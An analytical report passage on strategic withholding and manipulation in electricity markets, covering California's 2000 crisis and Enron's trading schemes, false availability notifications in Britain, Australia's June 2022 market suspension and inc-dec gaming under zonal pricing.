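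Duke had already sold about 90 per cent of its output at fixed prices, so it had little to gain from a higher spot price, and it ran its plants at nearly full capacity. The comparison is useful because Duke faced the same weather and market rules as the other companies, but Duke was only one company, with a small share of the southern capacity.

The result depends on whether the idle plants could have run. When Joskow and Kahn counted only units that were already producing something in a given hour, the June gap fell to 1,770 MW, and reserves could explain all but about 450 MW. Reserves could explain the entire August gap. This test favours the owners by treating every idle unit as broken, but Joskow and Kahn could not tell from public data which units were.

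### Harvey and Hogan's objections

The most persistent critics were William Hogan and Scott Harvey. In *On the Exercise of Market Power Through Strategic Withholding* (2001), they responded to an earlier version of Joskow and Kahn's work. In *Identifying the Exercise of Market Power* (2001), Joskow and Kahn accepted some of their points and answered the rest.

Neither side was entirely disinterested. Southern California Edison, a utility that had to buy power at these prices, commissioned Joskow and Kahn's research. Harvey and Hogan testified for several power sellers in 2002. Borenstein sat on the Power Exchange's governing board, and Wolak chaired California ISO's market surveillance committee.

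Some objections concerned errors in the model. Joskow and Kahn had divided each month into only ten levels of demand, which smoothed over the steepest part of the cost curve and could make their estimate of the competitive price too low. They had also compared that estimate only with day-ahead prices. They increased the number of levels to 100, made several other corrections, and added real-time and reserve prices. The estimated gap between actual and competitive prices in June then grew from $57 to $90/MWh, because the broader measure of actual prices rose by more than the competitive estimate.

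Harvey and Hogan also argued that a model of hourly running costs leaves out start-up times, start-up costs and the need to keep some plants running at a loss overnight. An owner who expects a quiet day may leave a steam plant off, and if demand turns out to be high, the idle plant looks the same as withholding. For example, a unit called Alamitos 2 lost money on 17 June once they included these costs.

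Joskow and Kahn replied that this was the only full-day loss in 660 cases in their June sample. If owners were bad at forecasting, they should also have started plants unnecessarily and lost money more often. Prices were so high, however, that even a plant started by mistake would usually have made a profit, which weakens this reply. But those high prices also make it harder to believe that owners left thousands of megawatts idle out of caution. Borenstein and colleagues calculated that start-up costs came to about $39 million over their 29-month period, less than 1 per cent of the payments they attributed to market power.

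*Measuring Welfare in Restructured Electricity Markets* found that the usual method overstated losses in the Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Maryland market because it ignored operating constraints. This result concerns the production costs wasted when expensive plants run in place of cheaper ones. In California, these costs made up about $350 million of the $4.4 billion estimate for the summer of 2000, so correcting them would leave most of the estimate in place. But operating constraints can also change the competitive price, and the size of the error from ignoring that effect in California is less certain.

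Environmental rules limited the hours some plants could run, so an owner might reasonably save those hours for later. Joskow and Kahn accepted this objection and concentrated on June partly for that reason. Breakdowns were harder to settle because owners have some discretion in deciding whether a fault is serious enough to stop a plant. Joskow and Kahn argued that, since the gap was unusually large, owners should have to show that their outages were real. The gap is a reasonable basis for an investigation, but it does not prove that any particular outage was false.

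Harvey and Hogan pointed out that AES had large forward sales yet high outage rates, which seemed to undermine the comparison with Duke. Joskow and Kahn answered that AES had effectively rented its plants to the energy company Williams. Williams decided how much to produce and gained when prices rose. Williams had also settled a case with FERC over alleged withholding in April and May 2000.

The objections add considerable uncertainty, but Harvey and Hogan did not offer their own estimate of the competitive price. Market power remains the best explanation for a large part of the summer price rise, and a reasonable central estimate is that it accounted for about half of that summer's spending. The evidence that particular plants were deliberately kept idle is weaker.

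FERC's staff concluded that supply shortages and a badly flawed market design were the root causes of the crisis, and that manipulation would not have succeeded without them. This is compatible with the economists' estimates, which measure how much buyers overpaid rather than what made the overpayment possible. The staff also found that high offers had raised spot prices, but their investigation did not cover physical withholding.

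### Enron's schemes

Enron, a Texas energy trading company, was not one of the five firms that had bought the utilities' gas plants. FERC's staff estimated that it made more than $500 million in 2000 and 2001 from financial speculation on its own online trading platform. But its best-known schemes worked by giving California ISO false information. Enron's lawyers described these schemes in December 2000 memos, using the traders' nicknames for them.

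In **Fat Boy**, traders overstated demand so that they could sell power at the real-time price, which they expected to be higher than the day-ahead price. The rules required every schedule to match generation with demand, and California ISO took the scheduled demand as true. For example, Enron could schedule 1,000 MW of generation to supply a subsidiary whose customers would use only 500 MW. The other 500 MW flowed onto the grid, and California ISO paid the real-time price for it.

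The utilities, by contrast, had a reason to understate demand. By asking for less power a day ahead, they could lower the Power Exchange price and buy the rest in real time. Borenstein, Bushnell and colleagues, in *Trading Inefficiencies in California's Electricity Markets*, partly attributed the sharp divergence between Power Exchange and real-time prices from May 2000 to one buyer's attempt to push prices down. Enron's surplus may therefore sometimes have helped the operator to cover a shortage. But some schedules understated demand and others overstated it, and the operator had to correct the difference at the last minute.

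**Death Star** used a circular schedule. Suppose a line from north to south can carry 1,000 MW and other firms have scheduled 1,100 MW on it. Enron schedules 100 MW in the opposite direction, from southern California to Oregon. This appears to bring the flow down to 1,000 MW, so California ISO pays Enron for relieving the congestion. Enron then schedules the same 100 MW back to southern California over lines outside California ISO's control.

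No energy has moved, and the line still carries 1,100 MW. In the equation f = Hp, the operator's list of injections p contains 100 MW entering in the south and 100 MW leaving in the north. Across the whole western grid, the return schedule cancels both entries, so the true change in p is zero. The operator had assumed that the injections and withdrawals scheduled at its borders were real. The lawyers wrote that Enron was paid "without actually moving any energy or relieving any congestion". Inc-dec gaming exploits similar payments, but with real changes in output.

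**Ricochet** used false imports. Enron bought power in California a day ahead, at a price held down by the cap, and sent it on paper to a partner in another state. It then brought the power back and sold it to California ISO as an import, for which the operator would pay more than the cap when supplies were short. The operator accepted the stated origin, so it counted power that had been available in California all along as outside supply. The export also made the state look shorter of power the day before than it was.

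Simply exporting power could do more direct harm. Enron's lawyers noted that traders could buy power in California for $250 and sell it elsewhere for $1,200. They acknowledged that these exports might have contributed to an emergency declared the day before they wrote.

In **Get Shorty**, Enron sold reserves it did not have. If it sold 100 MW of reserve a day ahead at $50/MW and bought it back closer to delivery at $20/MW, it would make $3,000 for each hour without owning a plant. The California ISO assumed that the reserve capacity it was offered was real. If Enron could not buy the reserve back in time, a dispatch that had passed an N-1 check could lack the capacity to replace a failed unit.

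FERC's staff found that many of these strategies broke anti-gaming rules in force since the market opened in 1998. No similarly reliable estimate exists of how much the four schemes added to prices. They probably added less to the overall cost than the markups on generation did, but they show that an operator with an accurate model of its network can still be wrong about demand, flows, imports and reserves at the same time.

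### Emergency measures, refunds and convictions

In real time, California ISO had to find power wherever it could and pay whatever sellers outside the normal market asked. When that was not enough, it had to reduce demand. Customers who had agreed to interruptions in return for lower rates had to cut their use 20 times between January and October 2000, compared with once in 1999. The state avoided blackouts in the December emergency by stopping two large water pumps, but by January blackouts were the only option left.

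Buyers recovered some of the money through a long series of refund cases and settlements. A FERC judge estimated in December 2002 that sellers owed $1.8 billion in refunds. In March 2003, FERC said the total would be higher because it would recalculate prices using gas costs less affected by manipulation. But the refund period began on 2 October 2000, so it excluded most of the summer the economists had studied. FERC staff recommended separate proceedings to recover profits from breaches of the market rules as far back as January 2000. Congress later passed a broader ban on manipulating energy markets.

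Three Enron traders, Timothy Belden, Jeffrey Richter and John Forney, pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud. None went to prison. Belden, who had led the trading operation, forfeited $2.1 million and received two years of supervised release. Richter and Forney received probation and fines of $10,000 and $4,000 respectively.

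## Can an operator trust what a plant says about its own availability?

Joskow and Kahn could not tell from public data which of California's idle plants had really broken down. System operators have better data, but much of it comes from the owners. To dispatch a plant, an operator needs to know how much it could produce, but a meter measures only what it is producing.

Let gᵢₜ be the output of unit i in period t, and let uᵢₜ be 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. The owner's declarations then enter the dispatch program as constraints:

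| The owner declares | Constraint | A false value can |
|---|---|---|
| Outages and maximum output, aᵢₜ | gᵢₜ ≤ aᵢₜuᵢₜ | hide capacity, or promise capacity that does not exist |
| Minimum stable output, mᵢ | gᵢₜ ≥ mᵢuᵢₜ | force the operator to buy more than it needs |
| Ramp rate, rᵢ (how fast output can rise) | gᵢₜ − gᵢ,ₜ₋₁ ≤ rᵢ | make reserves look faster or slower than they are |
| Minimum run and down times | after a start or stop, uᵢₜ stays fixed for the declared number of periods | keep a plant on, or off, for too long |
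| Fuel stock, Fᵢ | Σₜ hᵢgᵢₜ ≤ Fᵢ, where hᵢ is fuel burned per MWh | make a plant run out early, or ration it needlessly |

A false price changes the order in which the operator uses the plants but leaves them able to follow any schedule it chooses, whereas a false technical value changes the feasible set (the schedules that satisfy every constraint). Suppose demand in the four-unit example is 170 MW, so the operator needs 10 MW from P. If firm P falsely declares a minimum output of 40 MW, the operator has to take all 40 MW and turn A2 down to 10 MW. Running costs rise by £1,800 an hour, even though no offer price has changed.

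Ramp rates matter more for security. At the usual demand of 150 MW, losing B leaves a gap of 60 MW, of which A2 can fill 10 MW and P the other 50 MW. If P can start at once and climb by 5 MW a minute, as its owner declares, the gap closes in ten minutes. If the true rate is 2 MW a minute, 30 MW is still missing after ten minutes. Even with the correct capacity for P, the operator's N-1 calculation misses this shortfall because it uses the declared ramp rate.

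More generally, let Tᵢ be the set of schedules that unit i can follow and Cᵢ the set its owner claims it can follow. The owner overstates the plant if Cᵢ contains schedules outside Tᵢ, and understates it if Tᵢ contains schedules outside Cᵢ. Overstatement can make a safety proof wrong, because the controller may rely on output that never arrives. Understatement leaves the approved schedules achievable, but there may be no safe schedule left to approve, as happens when firm A declares A2 unavailable.

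Ordinary operation exposes only overstated availability. A plant that cannot do what its owner claims will eventually miss a schedule, and the operator will see it. But the operator never asks for a schedule outside Cᵢ, the set the owner declared, so a plant never has to show that it could do more.

### Do plants fail more often when prices are high?

Operators rarely see understatement directly, so economists have looked for it in the timing of failures. Companies trading on Nord Pool, the Nordic and Baltic power exchange, must announce any change in production of more than 100 MW that lasts over an hour. Fogelberg and Lazarczyk (2014), in *Strategic withholding through production failures*, collected 1,327 messages about failures affecting Sweden in 2011 and 2012. Hydroelectric plants accounted for 618 of them, nuclear for 341, gas for 99 and oil for 75.

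Many things can affect both prices and failures, so the study used daily temperature as an instrument, measuring the effect of price on failures using only the price variation that temperature predicts. Cold weather raises Swedish prices because many homes use electric heating. The method assumes that ordinary cold does not break power plants. The messages describe each fault, so the study could exclude failures caused by freezing.

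A 1 per cent rise in price was associated with a 0.28 per cent increase in their measure of failure messages. The increase was 0.16 per cent for oil and 0.13 per cent for gas, with no significant effect for nuclear or hydro. This fits the theory, since an owner loses little profit by stopping an expensive oil unit and a lot by stopping a nuclear one.

For the version published in 2019, Fogelberg and Lazarczyk added precipitation as a second instrument. They found that a price rise of €1/MWh went with 6.3 per cent more failure reports for oil and 5.2 per cent more for gas. These figures are far larger than the working paper's, mostly because the two versions use different scales. The working paper added one to each day's count before taking logarithms, which shrinks percentage changes when most days have no messages. Converted to the later scale at the average price of about €40, its estimates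 are roughly 5 per cent for oil and 3 per cent for gas.

Of the 1,327 messages, 863 were updates on failures that owners had already announced. The price effect was larger for updates than for new failures (0.23 against 0.19 per cent), and Fogelberg and Lazarczyk took this as a sign that owners prolong outages more than they invent them. But the difference is well within the margin of error, and owners may simply send more updates when prices are high.

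A bigger difficulty is that oil and gas plants in Sweden run mostly when demand is high. An idle plant has few chances to break down, so honest owners would also report more failures on cold days when prices are high. The working paper controlled for total production in four broad bands, but those bands do not show whether the oil plants were running. Controlling for temperature does not solve this, because cold weather brings those plants into use.

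*Strategic capacity withholding through failures in the German-Austrian electricity market* (Bergler, Heim and Hüschelrath, 2017) partly addresses this problem by separating failures it classes as strategic from those it classes as non-strategic. It found that when prices were higher, marginal plants had more capacity unusable because of strategic failures, but not because of non-strategic ones. If plants were failing more because they were running harder, non-strategic failures should have increased too. The result is stronger evidence of withholding than a simple correlation, if the classification is right. In New England, by contrast, Potomac Economics found no significant evidence of withholding.

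Even a strong correlation between prices and outages is weak evidence about any particular outage. In the published Swedish figures, a price €15 higher is associated with nearly twice as many failure messages from oil plants. Even if strategy explained the whole increase, about half the messages on such a day would have appeared anyway, so an accusation against any one owner would be wrong about half the time. The owner may also have timed the outage strategically even though the fault is real. A plant with a small steam leak can often run until the weekend, so an engineer who stops it on Tuesday afternoon may be acting out of caution, or may be trying to raise the price for the company's other plants.

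### InterGen's withdrawn notifications

In Britain, each large generator sends the system operator a physical notification, its best estimate of what a plant will produce in each period. Ofgem's *Final notice regarding the imposition of a financial penalty* (2020) sets out how InterGen, a power station owner, used false notifications on four days in October and November 2016. Ofgem is the British energy regulator. The scheme had four steps:

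1. Usually between 07:00 and 11:30, traders told the operator that one or more plants would stop at about noon and stay off for the rest of the day. They called this "pulling the PN".
2. The operator needed the plants for the evening peak, from about 17:00 to 19:00, so it paid them to run at minimum output through the afternoon.
3. On several occasions traders also raised the declared minimum output, for no technical reason, so that the operator had to buy more.
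4. Between 13:30 and 15:30, generally once they had secured the payments, traders sent new notifications showing that the plants would run through the peak after all.

InterGen had already sold electricity for the evening and had not bought enough from others to cover those sales, so it needed to run its plants whether or not the operator paid. The false minimum could be expensive on its own. For example, raising it from 200 to 300 MW for five hours would make the operator buy an extra 500 MWh.

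The notifications concerned the company's intentions, which no meter can record. The operator could see the plants running in the morning, but an honest owner might also decide to shut down at noon. The pattern became suspicious only when the company put the plants back on the schedule after securing payment, and by then the operator had committed to buying the power.

An alert from another market participant led to the investigation, which began in May 2017, according to NS Energy's *Ofgem found InterGen's behaviour breached the Grid Code and Article 5*. Ofgem issued its final notice in March 2020. InterGen agreed to repay £12.8 million, Ofgem's estimate of the company's gain from the manipulation, and to pay a penalty of £24.5 million, reduced from £35 million because it settled early. A company facing the same gain and total bill would still expect to profit if it thought its chance of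 being caught was less than about one in three.

An operator can also receive false technical data for years without anyone intending to deceive it. Ofgem found through its monitoring that an EDF subsidiary had regularly misled the operator about its plant's capabilities from September 2017 to March 2020. Ofgem accepted that the breach was inadvertent, and the company paid £6 million.

Ofgem later introduced a licence condition on inflexible offers. It restricts the profit a slow-starting plant can make from the operator after withdrawing its planned output during the day. The condition is easier to enforce than a ban on false notifications, because the regulator does not have to prove what the traders intended. But an owner can still withdraw the plant, because the condition limits only what the operator pays.

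### Huntly's missed instructions

A plant can also fall short of its stated availability when nobody is trying to profit. On 26 January 2024, Unit 5 at Genesis Energy's Huntly power station in New Zealand was restarting after an outage. A thermal unit has to warm up before it can safely increase its output, and this one was warming more slowly than Genesis had expected.

News Wire's *Genesis Energy fined a record $301,875 after Huntly power station fell short* (2026) reports that Genesis cut the unit's offer from 192 to 120 MW at 5.57am. Three minutes later the system operator raised its instruction from 70 to 82.5 MW, but the unit stayed at 70 MW and Genesis did not revise the offer again. From 7am the unit again failed to climb as fast as instructed, and it did not comply until 7.18am.

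The shortfall was small, but it could have affected security. According to a statement quoted by B2B News (2025), stations keeping the frequency steady may have had to run near the top of their range. This would have left them less able to respond if another plant had failed.

New Zealand's regulator, the Electricity Authority, reports that the Rulings Panel fined Genesis NZ$301,875 for the breach. The panel accepted that the safety reason was genuine and that Genesis had not sought or made a financial gain. Genesis could have complied with the rules by lowering its offer to what the unit could produce or by immediately telling the operator why it could not follow the instruction. The fine was higher because Genesis had reported 17 breaches of the same rule since January 2020 and received seven warning letters.

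The unit's true limits depended on its temperature, so a world model with a fixed ramp rate would be wrong during some restarts even if the owner were honest. Genesis has since agreed with the operator to offer the unit at its higher potential start-up levels and revise the offers downwards if it warms too slowly. This avoids wasting capacity, but a controller that treated those offers as guaranteed would be assuming that the unit always warms quickly enough.

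### What checks can establish

Operators and regulators have several ways to compare Cᵢ with Tᵢ, and most of them work better against overstatement:

| Check | What it can catch | How quickly | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metering and telemetry (live data from the plant) | Output or ramping below the instruction | Seconds to minutes | Capacity the operator did not call |
| Unannounced test | Overstated output, ramp rate or starting speed | Minutes to hours | Capacity the owner has declared broken |
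| Fuel records | Overstated or understated stocks | Hours to days | Future deliveries that fail to arrive |
| Site inspection | Invented faults | Days or longer | Whether a minor fault justified a shutdown |

Metering can firmly limit how long some errors last. If the controller compares output with its instructions every minute, it can detect a missing 10 MW within about a minute and call on reserves. For the safety case to hold, there must be enough reserve to cover the largest possible shortfall until the replacement power arrives. Metering also gives a lower bound on capability, since a unit that produced 40 MW yesterday can produce at least 40 MW today unless something has changed, but the owner can avoid this bound by claiming that something has. Customers who sell reductions in demand are harder to check, because no meter can measure what they would otherwise have used.

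Unannounced tests extend this evidence to plants that rarely run, but it takes many tests to establish high reliability. If a plant passes ten independent tests, its failure rate could still be as high as 26 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent takes 299 passes in a row. Each test uses fuel and wears the plant, and the calculation holds only if the plant behaves the same way when the system is short of power and its owner has most to gain from a failure. Tests are also little use against owners who understate their plants' availability, since an operator cannot safely order a plant to run if its owner says the turbine is damaged.

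Inspection is the most direct check on a claimed fault. An engineer can confirm that a pump has failed, and maintenance records may show when the owner learned of it. But a visit takes time to arrange, and a shortage may last only an hour or two. By the time the inspector arrives, the owner may have repaired the fault or may falsely claim to have done so.

Penalties for non-delivery discourage owners from promising too much, but can also lead them to promise too little. Suppose firm P expects to make £40 on each of its last 10 MW, but fails to deliver them one time in twenty. A penalty of £1,000 per missing megawatt would cost it an average of £50 for each of those megawatts, so it does better by declaring only 40 MW. The operator cannot distinguish this honest caution from withholding. A stricter penalty therefore makes declared capacity more dependable but reduces the amount declared.

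A controller can allow for moderate overstatement by relying on somewhat less than each owner declares. Applying the same discount to an understated plant would only worsen the shortage. To protect against understatement, the controller needs capacity from other owners, and it may need a lot because one owner can withdraw several units at once. If firm A withdrew both its units in the four-unit example, B and P would provide 110 MW, and losing B would leave only 50 MW. To remain N-1 secure, the grid would need another 100 MW from other owners, in units no larger than 60 MW. That extra capacity would cover the withdrawal whether firm A's reasons were true or false, and also if it withdrew openly, as Australian generators did under a price cap in June 2022.

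## Why did generators withdraw from Australia's market in June 2022?

Owners of Australian power plants stopped offering thousands of megawatts in June 2022, mostly after a price cap meant to protect customers had taken effect. The market covers Queensland, New South Wales, Victoria, South Australia and Tasmania, each with its own price. If a state's five-minute prices over the previous seven days added up to more than A$1,359,100, an average of about A$674/MWh, a cap of A$300/MWh replaced the usual limit of A$15,100/MWh.

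Supply was tight before the generators withdrew. Coal suppliers had delivered less than power stations ordered, cold weather had come early, and upgrade work on the interconnector from New South Wales limited imports into Queensland. By 14 June, about 6,600 MW of large plants, in addition to the withdrawn capacity, was out of service for repair or maintenance, equal to a fifth of peak winter demand.

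### Two weeks in June

*NEM market suspension and operational challenges in June 2022* (2022), a report by the market operator, AEMO, gives the following sequence of events. A direction is an order to a plant to run or make capacity available.

| Date | Main events | Capacity AEMO directed that day (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 June | First withdrawals, in Queensland | 260 |
| 11 June | No directions | 0 |
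| 12 June | Queensland passes the threshold at 18:50 and the cap takes effect | 260 |
| 13 June | Interconnector into Queensland exceeds its secure limit; New South Wales, South Australia and Victoria pass the threshold in the evening | 3,544 |
| 14 June | AEMO calls on 300 MW of emergency reserves | 4,868 |
| 15 June | AEMO suspends the market at about 14:00 and calls on 540 MW of emergency reserves | 4,945 |
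| 16 June | AEMO continues to schedule plants through directions | 3,849 |
| 17 June | Frequency falls to 49.79 Hz | 2,528 |
| 18–22 June | Large units return to service | 4,565, falling to 899 |
| 23 June | Market pricing resumes at 04:00 | 0 |
| 24 June | Suspension ends at 14:00 | 0 |

AEMO did not forecast the first shortage. At 18:21 on 10 June, it announced that Queensland had been in a level 2 lack of reserve since 18:00, meaning one large failure could force AEMO to cut off customers. Reserves fell to 311 MW, below the required 524 MW. The A$300/MWh price cap began two days later, so losses under it cannot directly explain this first withdrawal. AEMO observed that bidding changed as prices approached the threshold but did not establish why. Some owners may have been saving fuel, and others may have hoped for a higher price.

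Withdrawals grew once the cap applied. They also spread beyond Queensland before the other states reached the threshold, because the rules held down prices in any mainland state that was exporting power to a capped one. AEMO found that on 13 June owners offered 1,000–3,000 MW less than they said their plants could physically produce. On 21 June, during the market suspension, the gap was 6,000–11,000 MW. Some of that capacity needed up to a day's notice, and the figures don't account for how long each plant's fuel would last.

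By the end of 21 June, AEMO had 9,673 MW under direction, about a third of that day's peak demand. It never had to disconnect customers against their will, but without its interventions it expected shortfalls of up to about a third of peak winter demand at certain times.

### An hour beyond the secure limit

From about 06:28 to 07:30 on 13 June, the power flowing from New South Wales into Queensland exceeded the network's secure limit, by 387 MW at 07:00. The limit was meant to prevent a voltage collapse if Queensland lost its Kogan Creek generator, the largest single failure AEMO had to plan for. The system therefore did not meet the N-1 standard for about an hour, though no customer lost power.

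AEMO formally found that the breach lasted more than 30 minutes because the plants it had directed took time to start and increase their output. It attributed the reserve shortage that caused the breach largely to a sharp fall in the capacity on offer before 06:00. AEMO began issuing directions at 06:00 and eventually called on 938 MW, but many of the plants did not start to increase output until about 06:55. AEMO judged that disconnecting customers, which would have taken around 15 minutes, would not have ended the breach much sooner.

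A controller with perfect data on the lines and the plants' ramp rates could still have failed to foresee this breach, because it would also have needed to predict the fall in offers.

The frequency drop on 17 June happened in similar conditions. Demand rose by about 900 MW in 15 minutes, faster than AEMO had forecast. AEMO normally keeps at least 220 MW of capacity ready to correct small frequency errors, but it had as little as 58 MW, probably because so few generators were available. The frequency technically stayed within the Australian standard.

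### How the cap prolonged itself

The rules continued to count uncapped prices towards the threshold, so owners would prolong the cap by staying out of the market. When AEMO intervened, it had to calculate what the price would have been without intervention. So little capacity was on offer that this hypothetical price reached A$15,100/MWh in 56 per cent of New South Wales intervals between the start of the Queensland cap and the suspension. Queensland's seven-day total passed A$9.7 million, seven times the threshold, although sellers there received no more than A$300/MWh.

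Meanwhile, AEMO's staff had to enter directions into the dispatch software by hand as extra constraints, and some of these conflicted with other limits. In about 200 five-minute intervals over three days, the software could not find a schedule that satisfied every constraint, and its automatic procedure for relaxing them also failed. AEMO normally has to resolve one or two such intervals a year. A proof that a controller is safe whenever a feasible schedule exists would not have applied to those intervals.

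AEMO suspended the market because it could no longer operate the market according to the rules. High prices alone would not have justified the suspension. During the suspension, AEMO set prices from a published schedule that never exceeded A$300/MWh. These prices also counted towards the seven-day total, which fell as the earlier extreme prices dropped out. About 2,500 MW of plant returned from outages over the same period, which made normal dispatch possible again.

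### Why running no longer paid

The cost of fuel was the simplest reason to withdraw. By mid-May, gas in the eastern states cost A$30–50 per gigajoule. A plant that burns 10 gigajoules to produce a megawatt-hour would spend A$300–500 on gas alone. Victoria capped its gas price at A$40 on 30 May, but the plant would still lose A$100 on every megawatt-hour it sold under the A$300 electricity cap.

Other owners had too little fuel or water to run continuously. They would normally save it for the hours with the highest prices, which are usually when the grid needs it most. Under the cap, the price could be A$300/MWh both at noon and at the evening peak, so owners could no longer use it to decide when to run. Storage plants also get back less energy than they take in, so a battery that buys and sells at A$300/MWh loses money on every cycle.

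The cap also affected large customers and Basslink, the cable between Tasmania and Victoria. On 10 June, large customers in New South Wales and Victoria had cut about 630 MW of demand at the evening peak, largely in response to high prices. The cap gave them less reason to do so. Basslink could accumulate large losses by carrying power from Tasmania, where prices were high and uncapped, to Victoria, where they were capped. On 14 June its operator stopped making it available for exports to the mainland.

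The four-unit example shows how a cap can weaken the grid without saving anyone money. Suppose the operator imposes a cap of £50/MWh. At the usual demand of 150 MW the price is £40, so customers pay the same as before. But firm P's plant costs £100/MWh to run, so P would lose £50 on each megawatt-hour if the operator called on it. P therefore withdraws, and spare capacity falls from 60 to 10 MW even though no plant has failed. If A1 or B then fails, 50 MW of demand goes unserved. P's honest response to a badly set cap would therefore do more damage than firm A's false declaration, which left 40 MW unserved.

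### Paying plants that run at a loss

In principle, compensation can remove P's reason to withdraw. If demand rises to 170 MW, the operator needs 10 MW from P. Without the cap, P sets the price at £100 and customers pay £17,000 for the hour. With the cap, they pay £8,500 at £50/MWh plus £500 to cover P's loss, or £9,000 in total. The trading firm Pacific Energy likewise argued to Australian regulators that compensating a few expensive plants costs less than letting them set the price for everyone.

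The argument works only if P expects to receive the money. In June 2022, an owner that kept offering under the cap could apply for compensation afterwards, while one that waited for a direction would receive a provisional payment and could claim more later. Waiting for a direction was the more predictable way to get paid, because the timetable AEMO (2022) presented during the suspension put the first provisional payments for directions on 13 July but gave no date for settling claims under the cap.

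This arrangement also made AEMO's work harder, because it had to identify, contact and schedule each directed plant. Plants that offer voluntarily enter the normal dispatch calculation. A direction can also arrive too late to keep the grid secure even when the plant obeys it, as happened on 13 June.

### What the regulator accepted

The Australian Energy Regulator (AER) announced the results of its investigation in December 2022. It had required generators' employees to attend interviews and examined emails and recorded phone calls. It found that some generators' withdrawals contributed significantly to the need for directions, and that several owners seemed to have little or no regard for the effect on the wider system.

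The AER nevertheless accepted that owners might have had reasonable cause to withdraw if they were short of fuel or saving it for peak periods. It was less convinced by owners who said they feared running at a loss, because the compensation scheme existed to cover such losses. This distinction is sensible if owners understood and trusted the scheme, but several companies and user groups told the rule-makers that it was unclear.

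The rules let owners hold back available capacity for commercial reasons, but owners needed reasonable cause for any action that led AEMO to issue a direction. A decision to withhold capacity that was lawful on an ordinary day could therefore breach the rules when reserves were low.

The generators blamed the rules. The *Statement on June Energy Crisis* from their industry association, the Australian Energy Council, called the cap counter-productive and said that owners had been dealing with unprecedented events in real time. The council's *AEMO Market Suspension Report* argued that the market had performed remarkably well until 12 June and that the shortage was of energy rather than capacity. An energy shortage fits the reports of low coal stocks and scarce gas. But the council's view of the market's performance is too generous, since AEMO had already needed to direct plants on 10 June.

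The timing and the fuel costs strongly suggest that the price cap caused much of the later withdrawal, but its share is unclear because fuel was also running short at the time.

Most of this conduct differs from InterGen's false notifications in Britain because the Australian owners generally told AEMO that their plants could run and then declined to offer them. The usual motive for physical withholding is to raise the price, which was still possible before 12 June but not while a shortage held the price at the cap.

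Two kinds of conduct could have amounted to manipulation: misstating what a plant could do, and withdrawing it to collect compensation for being directed to run. When AER announced its findings, it did not accuse any owner of withdrawing plants for compensation. It did find late changes to offers, weak record-keeping and poor practice in how owners reported their plants' physical capability, and it was still investigating one generator over its capability reports. AEMO also believed that fuel limits at the time had been significantly tighter than owners had forecast. A controller that relied on those forecasts could have scheduled energy that the plants did not have the fuel to produce.

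### Changes since 2022

The Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC), which makes the market's rules, doubled the cap to A$600/MWh from December 2022. AEMC's *Amending the administered price cap* (2022) estimates that 3,500–5,900 MW of capacity had running costs between the old and new caps. AEMC also recalculated June's prices with the higher cap and found only small changes in the cost of contracts. That calculation left owners' offers unchanged, so it could not show how many plants would have stayed in the market.

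Enel X, which organises paid reductions in demand, and the Energy Users Association of Australia thought AEMC should fix the compensation scheme rather than raise the price cap. By then, AEMO had received claims for A$205 million in compensation and emergency reserve payments, and the rules pass most such costs to electricity retailers. Energy Consumers Australia's *Submission to AEMC on amending the administered price cap* (2022) supported the increase, arguing that the old cap had not capped or reduced prices in June.

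AEMC (2023) later kept the cap at A$600 from July 2025 to June 2028, although the panel that advises on reliability had recommended A$500. It also decided to raise the seven-day threshold in steps. Fuel can still become too expensive for generators to recover their costs under a fixed cap. The plant in the earlier calculation would again lose money at the cap if gas rose above A$60 per gigajoule. The higher cap applied in New South Wales for a week in May 2024, according to the International Business Times' *Consumers Face Rise In Power Prices As Companies Exploit Outages*, but a week in one state is weak evidence of how it would perform in a national fuel shortage.

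Compensation rules have taken longer to change. After a review lasting more than a year, AEMC (2024) recommended that every type of compensation should cover opportunity costs, such as the income an owner gives up by using scarce water today instead of next week. This would give owners of hydroelectric plants and batteries a better reason to keep offering electricity. But someone would have to estimate what the water would have earned, which is harder to verify than a fuel bill. AEMC's *Improving compensation frameworks* (2026), published in July, contains a draft rule based on the review that would clarify how to calculate compensation and make the arrangements for directions, suspensions and price caps more consistent.

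Neither the higher cap nor the draft rule requires owners to offer plants that can run. AER had suggested ways to tighten the rules so that generators keep producing when the system is under stress, and AEMO had asked owners to keep their declared availability and fuel limits up to date. A duty to offer would cover plants that stand idle for commercial reasons, but it would not provide fuel. It would also give owners who expect to lose money a new reason to report a fault, and AEMO would lose the accurate information about idle capacity that it relied on to direct plants in June 2022.

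## How do generators profit when market zones ignore network limits?

Each Australian state had its own electricity price in June 2022, so a shortage in Queensland did not have to raise prices in Tasmania. Great Britain has a single wholesale price, even when the lines out of Scotland are full and an extra megawatt there is worth far less than one in London. Generators can profit from that difference by selling power they know the network cannot carry.

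Under zonal pricing, everyone in an area gets the same price, and the auction that sets it ignores the limits of the lines inside that area. Nodal pricing accounts for those limits and gives each connection point, or node, its own price. When a line is full, the price falls on the side with surplus generation and rises on the other. Holmberg (2024), in *The inc-dec game and how to mitigate it*, reports that most European countries have a single zone, while every deregulated market in the United States has moved to nodal pricing.

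A zonal auction can produce a schedule that the network cannot carry. The operator then has to redispatch plants before delivery, buying increases and decreases in their output. According to CEER's *Paper on redispatching* (2024), published by Europe's national energy regulators, combining zonal auctions with redispatch can easily lead to increase-decrease (inc-dec) gaming, in which firms distort their market offers to profit from the redispatch they expect.

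### One price and a full line

Suppose customers in the south use 120 MW and nobody in the north uses any. A northern plant can produce 100 MW at £30/MWh, and southern plants can produce as much as needed at £50/MWh. The line between the regions carries at most 60 MW. A zonal auction ignores this limit, so it accepts 100 MW from the north and 20 MW from the south and pays everyone £50/MWh. The operator must then cut northern production by 40 MW and increase southern production by the same amount.

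The operator pays southern plants £2,000 for the extra 40 MWh. The northern plant has already sold that power at £50/MWh and saves fuel by not producing it, so it can afford to buy the power back from the operator. If it pays the £30/MWh it saves, redispatch costs the operator £800. But if no other plant can relieve the line, the owner can offer to pay nothing, and redispatch costs £2,000.

| | One price, buy-back at £30 | One price, buy-back at £0 | Nodal prices, offers at cost |
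|---|---|---|---|
| Output, north and south (MW) | 60 and 60 | 60 and 60 | 60 and 60 |
| Price, north and south (£/MWh) | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 | 30 and 50 |
| Redispatch cost (£ per hour) | 800 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Northern plant's profit (£ per hour) | 2,000 | 3,200 | 0 |
| Total cost to customers (£ per hour) | 6,800 | 8,000 | 4,800 |

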